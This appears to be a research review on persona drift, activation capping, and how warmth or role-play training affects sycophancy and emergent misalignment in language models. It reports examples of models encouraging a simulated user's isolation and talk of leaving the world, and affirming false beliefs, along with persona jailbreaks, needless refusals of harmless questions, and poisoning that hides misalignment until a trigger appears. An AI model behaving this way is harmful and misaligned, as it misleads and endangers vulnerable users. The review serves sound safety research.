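Later work casts some doubt on whether coding always keeps a model in its default character. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models text from a long, real coding session, then asked them unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might choose Python. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style, answers from 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

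The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues measured style in answers to personal questions rather than activations during coding, and their sessions were far longer. A stated preference for Python is harmless, but it shows that an assistant may not return to its usual manner when a conversation becomes personal after hours of technical work.

### When drift becomes dangerous

A model can leave its default character without causing harm, as when it tells a bedtime story. To test whether leaving it makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues first had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked for something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant character, the more often the model complied. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance.

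The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant's end of the axis. The experiment assigned roles to the model, so it does not directly show what happens when a model drifts by itself.

The study's example conversations come closer to that situation. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama they were growing attached to it. Llama at first replied that its main purpose was to provide assistance, but later wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Llama gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion. The user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and eventually wrote of leaving the world behind. Llama encouraged the idea instead of responding to it as an emergency. Its activations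 had moved away from the assistant character during the conversation.

Unlike in the lawsuits over Character.AI, no real person was at risk, and nobody had told Llama to play a partner.

Qwen failed in a similar way with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. It promised to be with the user forever, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another conversation, the user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI consciousness. When they mentioned their family was worried, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

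These examples show that ordinary-looking conversations can end very badly, but not how often they do, because the researchers or a language model wrote the user's messages to imitate behaviour that might cause trouble. The examples also don't show whether the drift caused the dangerous replies or merely accompanied them. To find out, the researchers needed to prevent the drift and keep everything else the same.

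### Activation capping

They did this with activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the assistant's end of the axis. The formula is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, calculated as in the earlier example, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of v to bring the position up to τ.

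With the same invented axis, (0.8, −0.6), and τ set at 3, a reply with activations (4, 3) has a position of 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, which is 1.6 below τ. The formula adds 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6), or (1.28, −0.96), which changes the activations to (5.28, 2.04) and raises their position to 3. The formula would leave a reply whose position is 3.5 unchanged.

The researchers set the limit close to the default assistant's average position and applied it to every token, at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When they replayed the conversation about leaving the world behind, Llama still engaged with the user but suggested contact with other people, and it treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. Capping also prevented the worst replies in the two Qwen conversations.

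Since the user's messages were identical in both versions, the replays are good evidence that Llama's move away from the assistant character contributed to the harmful replies. They do not show whether the user would have been better off, because the simulated user could not respond to advice. It kept withdrawing from other people even after Llama suggested talking to them.

Some people assign a model a persona to get harmful answers from it. Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 such requests, and harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

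That is a large benefit with little apparent downside, but capping is not a complete safeguard. Before capping, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these requests, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to more than a quarter of them. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best ones, so the effect might be smaller on requests they did not use to choose those combinations.

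Capping would be easier to justify in a general assistant than in a companion app, whose customers pay for a character. With capping, Qwen could still take on a role, but nobody has tested whether Ruth would keep her warmth and odd habits or start to sound like a consultant. A small app that rents access to another company's model also usually cannot change the model's activations, so the company that runs the model would have to apply the capping.

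A simpler method is to insert a reminder into the conversation. Ding and colleagues added a short exchange restating how the assistant should answer, which restored the usual style in nearly all the models they measured. Their control tests suggest that the interruption itself may account for much of the effect. They tested the method after coding sessions, so it might not help a lonely user whose model has been saying all evening that it loves them.

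### Assigned characters that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), published a month before *The Assistant Axis*, seems to point the other way. It found that models with an assigned character became more like the default assistant as a conversation went on.

They tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with eight fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt told the model to stay in character even if someone asked directly whether it was an AI. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for a trip to Lyon.

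The researchers paused each dialogue at ten points and asked the model a separate set of questions. Some were harmful, and others only looked harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python script. This let them measure safety at different stages without the questions affecting the rest of the dialogue.

At first, models playing a character were more likely than the same models without one to answer harmful questions, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Gemini, for example, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address while playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff. The persona therefore made models worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, or gave them a character's reasons for refusing.

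As the dialogues continued, the models refused more of the harmful questions and behaved more as they did without a persona. Refusals of harmless questions fell during ordinary requests but rose during the interviews. The models also lost the characters' distinctive knowledge and style, and this happened faster when users asked for practical help. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it.

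This fading is a fault in a companion app, because a user who has talked to Ruth all evening will be disappointed if she starts to sound like a manual. But it also protects users, because a model that slips out of character is more likely to mention that it is an AI and to refuse a dangerous request. If the company keeps repeating Ruth's description to make her more consistent, it may remove some of this accidental protection.

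### How both results can be true

The two studies began with different characters and gave them different conversations.

| | Lu and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Character at the start | Default assistant | An assigned fictional character |
| User's messages | Written by another model in response to each reply | Prepared questions in shuffled order |
| Length | Up to 15 turns | More than 100 rounds |
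| Main measure of change | Activations | Answers and how well they fitted the character |
| Result | Emotional and philosophical talk moved models away from the default | Models moved towards the default, fastest with practical requests |

In both cases, the model kept only loosely to the character it started with, and practical requests tended to move it toward the assistant character. Lu and colleagues saw this even when the model had been assigned a role. In one conversation, Qwen began as a dishonest information broker, far from the default, and returned to the assistant's normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations.

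The subject of the conversation cannot be the whole explanation, because the fictional characters also faded during interviews about their own lives. The system prompt may lose influence as more text follows it. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that found models' attention to the prompt declined over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes that research as finding significant drift within eight rounds in an older Llama model.

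The prepared questions probably mattered too. An interviewer who asks about Lestat's favourite book and then his childhood, regardless of his answers, cannot grow attached to him. The simulated user who became attached to Llama could respond to each sign of affection with a more intimate message. Luz de Araujo and colleagues left out this kind of feedback to compare models fairly, but it is central to how people use AI companions.

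If a user mostly asks Ruth about the rules of the road, both studies suggest she will become more like an ordinary assistant. If he tells her every night that she is the only one who understands him, the prompt's fading influence may pull the model towards the assistant while his messages pull it away. Neither study shows which effect would be stronger.

### Long relationships with a spouse or child persona

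No experiment has tracked a model's activations over months of playing someone's wife or child. The study included a teenage character, Juno MacGuff, but interviewed her like any other character instead of having her talk to a parent. A 100-round dialogue is longer than almost any in a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, but it is short compared with the more than 5,000 messages that Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged with the chatbot Sarai in a few weeks.

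The models tested are another limitation. The three in *The Assistant Axis* were much less capable than the best commercial models of the time, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning before answering. Luz de Araujo and colleagues included one commercial model but could examine only its answers. Newer models may hold their default character more firmly, or play other characters more convincingly when they leave it.

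Simulated users may also exaggerate the problem. Lu and colleagues told theirs to behave naturally, but also said that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior". Liao and colleagues, who tested companion personas in *CompanionSafe*, went further and told the simulated user to keep up the pressure whenever the companion tried to calm things down. Some real users do this, but many would change the subject or end the conversation.

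Deng and colleagues collected 17,305 exchanges between real adults and companion characters, but they could not inspect the activations of the OpenAI model that played the characters. Juneja and Lomidze, who tested Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend, could not inspect its model's activations either.

Researchers could repeat Deng and colleagues' study with an open-weight model, randomly assigning adults to talk to a simulated romantic partner, a simulated friend or the default assistant. They could record the model's activations and replies for several months, with human monitors who would need to step in if a conversation became dangerous. The results would show whether the romantic partner gradually turns into the assistant, as Lestat did, or becomes less like it as the user confides in the character.

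## Whether warm or intimate characters make a model less truthful and less safe

Drift ends with the conversation, and a fault in Ruth's system prompt affects only the people who talk to Ruth. A fault from fine-tuning could also affect people who never asked for a warm character.

Most research on this question measures sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice.

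### Agreeable characters in a prompt

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether kinder characters are more sycophantic. They wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, including a financier who strips the assets of failing factories, a monk who prays for the suffering and a therapist for victims of domestic abuse. To measure how agreeable the characters were, they had each model in the study rate every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy from a standard personality questionnaire.

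The model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions on subjects from parenting to immigration, each ending with a question such as "Don't you agree?" Agreement scored one, partial agreement a half and disagreement zero.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, all small by 2026 standards. In nine of them, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.87 and was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, where agreeableness accounted for about 75% of the variation between characters. Of the other four models, one agreed with everything whatever its character, and three showed a negative correlation, including the largest model. (The paper's abstract reports a standardised effect as large as 2.33, but its tables contain none above 1.28.)

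The correlation in Llama is high, but the difference in scores is small. The more agreeable half of its characters averaged an agreement score of 9%, compared with 1% for the other half. With no character, Llama scored 36%. In all nine models, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the model did without a character. Playing a character therefore made these models less sycophantic overall, though the reduction was smaller when the character was agreeable.

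Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character gives the model something to stay consistent with. A monk or a financier has his own views, and Ruth might too, but a simulated wife described only as adoring her husband might not. The paper's sample characters are mostly defined by their jobs rather than by a relationship with the user.

The test also cannot distinguish flattery from sincere agreement. A therapist character may agree that school grades cause needless stress because such a therapist would think so. Researchers could check by also presenting the opposite opinion, since only a sycophant would agree with both.

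Warm prompts can also affect factual answers. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave two models system prompts that varied in warmth. GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer. With a prompt that demanded warmth in every reply, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. The same prompt improved Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics but halved its score on medical reasoning. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects avoided nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's losses, and a companion app could try this simple change.

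### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth trained into a model's weights. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing their content. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions, which were to make the replies sound like those of the user's "closest and most supportive friend".

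The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on these replies. Before and after training, each model answered questions with known answers.

| Test | Average rise in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which does not describe this average. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, so a rise of 7.4 points is substantial.

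The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm model offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Someone confiding in an AI companion may well be both sad and mistaken.

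To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

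When the researchers put the instructions for warmth in a system prompt instead, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. But Qwen's performance still dropped by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

### Whether warmth or the training data is to blame

Shi and colleagues argue that this research lacked an important control, which was to train on the original conversations without rewriting the replies. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell by nine points with both sets of replies, while its mathematics score fell by 14 points with the original replies and rose slightly with the warm ones.

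The cold models are good evidence against part of this objection, because they learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and did not get worse. But GPT-4o had also rewritten the replies they were trained on, and may have improved on the older chatbot's text. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models. Most likely, the data caused some of the damage in their experiment, while tone caused most of the gap between warm and cold models in the earlier one.

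Their next experiment supports the concern about warmth more than the paper's title suggests. They built a smaller dataset covering the same subjects as their tests and wrote two sets of replies to the same messages. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the subject, with direct answers to mathematics questions and sympathetic replies to people in distress. They used a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without that pressure.

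| Model | Honest answers before training | After warm training | After training with a varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty scores fell in all three models after warm training, and the varied tone gave a better result each time. The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's nine-point fall is about 11 answers, but the consistency across models makes the result harder to dismiss. Other scores, including those on common misconceptions, barely changed.

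Shi and colleagues found that adding sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to the questions made every model they tested this way more honest on MASK, but usually made medical reasoning worse. This is consistent with the finding that warm models give sad users more wrong answers, because a model can honestly state a false belief.

### How narrow training spreads

A warm model's wrong answers are at least related to what it learned, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

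Honesty can decline in the same way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56% to 46%.

Training on examples that look harmless can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of bad intent and moves away from its helpful default character. If so, the effect of training a model to play a wife would depend on what kind of speaker her lines suggest.

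Training a model on good examples as well as bad ones can hide the damage without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled coding tasks.

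A company that trained a general assistant on spouse role-play data would mix in a lot of ordinary data. The assistant could then pass every standard test and still become sycophantic whenever a user called it "darling".

Tests that cover only a few questions can also miss the damage because misalignment varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer to a particular question would be afterwards. Developers might use these activations to choose the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

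### Tracking a trait with persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, could show whether a trait is spreading before it appears in many answers. A persona vector is a direction like the Assistant Axis, but it corresponds to a single trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not.

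A reply's position along the vector indicates how strongly it expresses the trait, as with the Assistant Axis. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies this measure to models playing economic games. If a model's replies to ordinary questions moved towards sycophancy after it was trained to play a spouse, the developer would have an early warning.

*VSPO* (2026) notes that researchers also use persona vectors to change a trait, during training or afterwards. They can push the activations away from sycophancy while the model writes. Less obviously, they can push the activations towards sycophancy during training, a method called preventative steering. The push accounts for some of the sycophancy in the training examples, so the weights change less to fit it. The developer removes the push when training ends.

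In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning models on examples of an unwanted trait raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, reduced the trait but did not eliminate it. It mostly made the models safer in other respects too, though not in the sycophancy experiment with Llama. Each result comes from a single training run.

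A vector found before training might stop measuring the same thing afterwards, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning. Encouragingly, in the experiment with risky financial data, an honesty vector from the original Llama still worked on the misaligned version and raised its honesty above the original level. But it removed only about half of the misaligned answers, so restoring honesty did not make the model safe.

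### Inoculation prompting

A simpler way to limit the spread is to tell the model, during training only, that someone requested the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When they left the instruction out after training, the model wrote in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make the model use Spanish in general.

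The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including the one on unpopular tastes, and almost eliminated the broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

How well inoculation prevents sycophancy depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations in which the user always solved a maths problem correctly and the model praised the answer. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training that the user's solution was correct mostly prevented this, but telling it to praise the user mostly did not. Even changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction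 much less effective.

This matters for companion apps because a training prompt that says "You are his adoring wife" accounts for the affection, but may not account for her agreeing that the Earth is flat. The developer would probably need to name that fault in the prompt too, and Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for behaviour that developers can identify in advance.

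Some prompts can also still trigger the behaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return in response to the inoculation prompt itself, harmless prompts of a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding self-report examples to the training data reduces this problem.

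### Whether family role-play would spread

None of these experiments trained a model to be someone's spouse, child or parent. Warmth training comes closest, but Ibrahim and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from role-play, because their models kept the identity of an AI assistant and changed only how they spoke. (Their measure of warmth did count text as warmer if it was more likely to come from a friend or lover than from a stranger or enemy.)

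The strongest reason to expect some spread is that a devoted partner's lines would contain much of what made the warm models less accurate: sympathy, reassurance and few contradictions. They would also include false statements about the speaker, such as a simulated wife's account of her day at the office. Dubiński and colleagues list datasets of obvious lies and of replies in the persona of Hitler among those that cause emergent misalignment. A wife's invented day at the office is much more innocent, but the example of unpopular tastes shows that innocent data isn't always safe.

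Child characters raise a different worry because developers deliberately train simulated pupils to make mistakes. Training a model to give wrong algebra answers is more like training it on insecure code than training it to play an affectionate wife is. A model that learned to make mistakes too broadly might also give wrong answers to adults who wanted help with their accounts.

There are also good reasons to think family roles would be fairly harmless. A model's training data includes many novels and screenplays in which wives comfort their husbands, so such lines hardly suggest a malicious speaker. If each training conversation begins with a description of the character, that description may work as an inoculation prompt. Although warmth training made models less accurate, it did not make them more likely to help with harmful requests.

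Training a model on a kind character can even make it safer, if the character is also honest. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) invented a kind, polite, honest and empathetic person and had a language model answer hundreds of questions about personality and values as that person. They fine-tuned six models on the answers, together with ordinary scenes and a small number of refusals. Compared with standard safety training, this generally made the models better at resisting new kinds of attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The refusals may have contributed to these results, and resisting an attack is different from telling a sad user that he is wrong.

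Training a model to play an affectionate spouse would probably make it somewhat sycophantic outside that role too. It seems unlikely to cause the broadly malicious behavior seen in the insecure-code model unless the spouse is also manipulative or cruel. The effect of playing a parent is harder to predict, because a doting mother might agree with everything, while a strict one might correct the user more often than the default assistant does.

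| Role | Tested as a prompted character | Tested for spread after training |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse or romantic partner | Yes, for harmful replies, but not for accuracy on unrelated questions | No |
| Child | Yes, mostly for how realistically it imitates children's abilities | No, though developers have fine-tuned child characters |
| Parent or grandparent | Only through griefbot users' experiences | No |
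| Supportive friend | Yes, accuracy sometimes fell | Only the friend's tone, which raised errors |
| Kind and honest stranger | Some agreeable characters, with mixed results | Yes, the models became safer |

Outsiders can't compare Replika's model with an otherwise identical one that never played a partner, so tests of Replika do not fill the gap in the first row.

### An experiment that would decide it

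Researchers could settle much of this by giving several open-weight models the same users' messages with different replies, written as a wife, a mother, a young child, a close friend or the default assistant. Each character would need an affectionate version and a reserved one, to separate the effect of being a wife from the effect of being warm. The replies would have to be equally accurate, and the conversations would cover ordinary family life, with no sexual content.

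After training, the researchers would remove the character and test each model as a general assistant. The tests would include factual questions, the same questions from users who were sad or mistaken, requests for harmful help and the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The researchers would then repeat the tests with cues from family life, such as "darling" or "Mum". They would also measure the persona vector for sycophancy before and after training.

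| Errors rise after training on | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Every affectionate character, including the friend | Warmth spreads, and the family role adds little |
| Both the affectionate and the reserved wife, but not the friend | The role of spouse itself spreads |
| A family role, but only when the test includes a family cue | The fault is hidden from standard tests |
| The default assistant's replies as much as any character's | The conversations or the fine-tuning are to blame |

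The researchers would need around 3,000 questions per model to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 23%. They would need fewer if they compared the models' answers question by question. They should also repeat each training run several times, since a single run can give an unusual result. A university could afford this, since Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned most of their open-weight models on a server with two specialised processors.

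Half of the runs should include a description of the character in every training prompt, and the other half should leave it out. If the description kept the fault from spreading, developers would have an easy precaution for any family role. If it only hid the fault until a user spoke affectionately to the model, it would give developers false confidence, and they would do better to keep the spouse character in a separate model that nobody uses for tax or medical questions.
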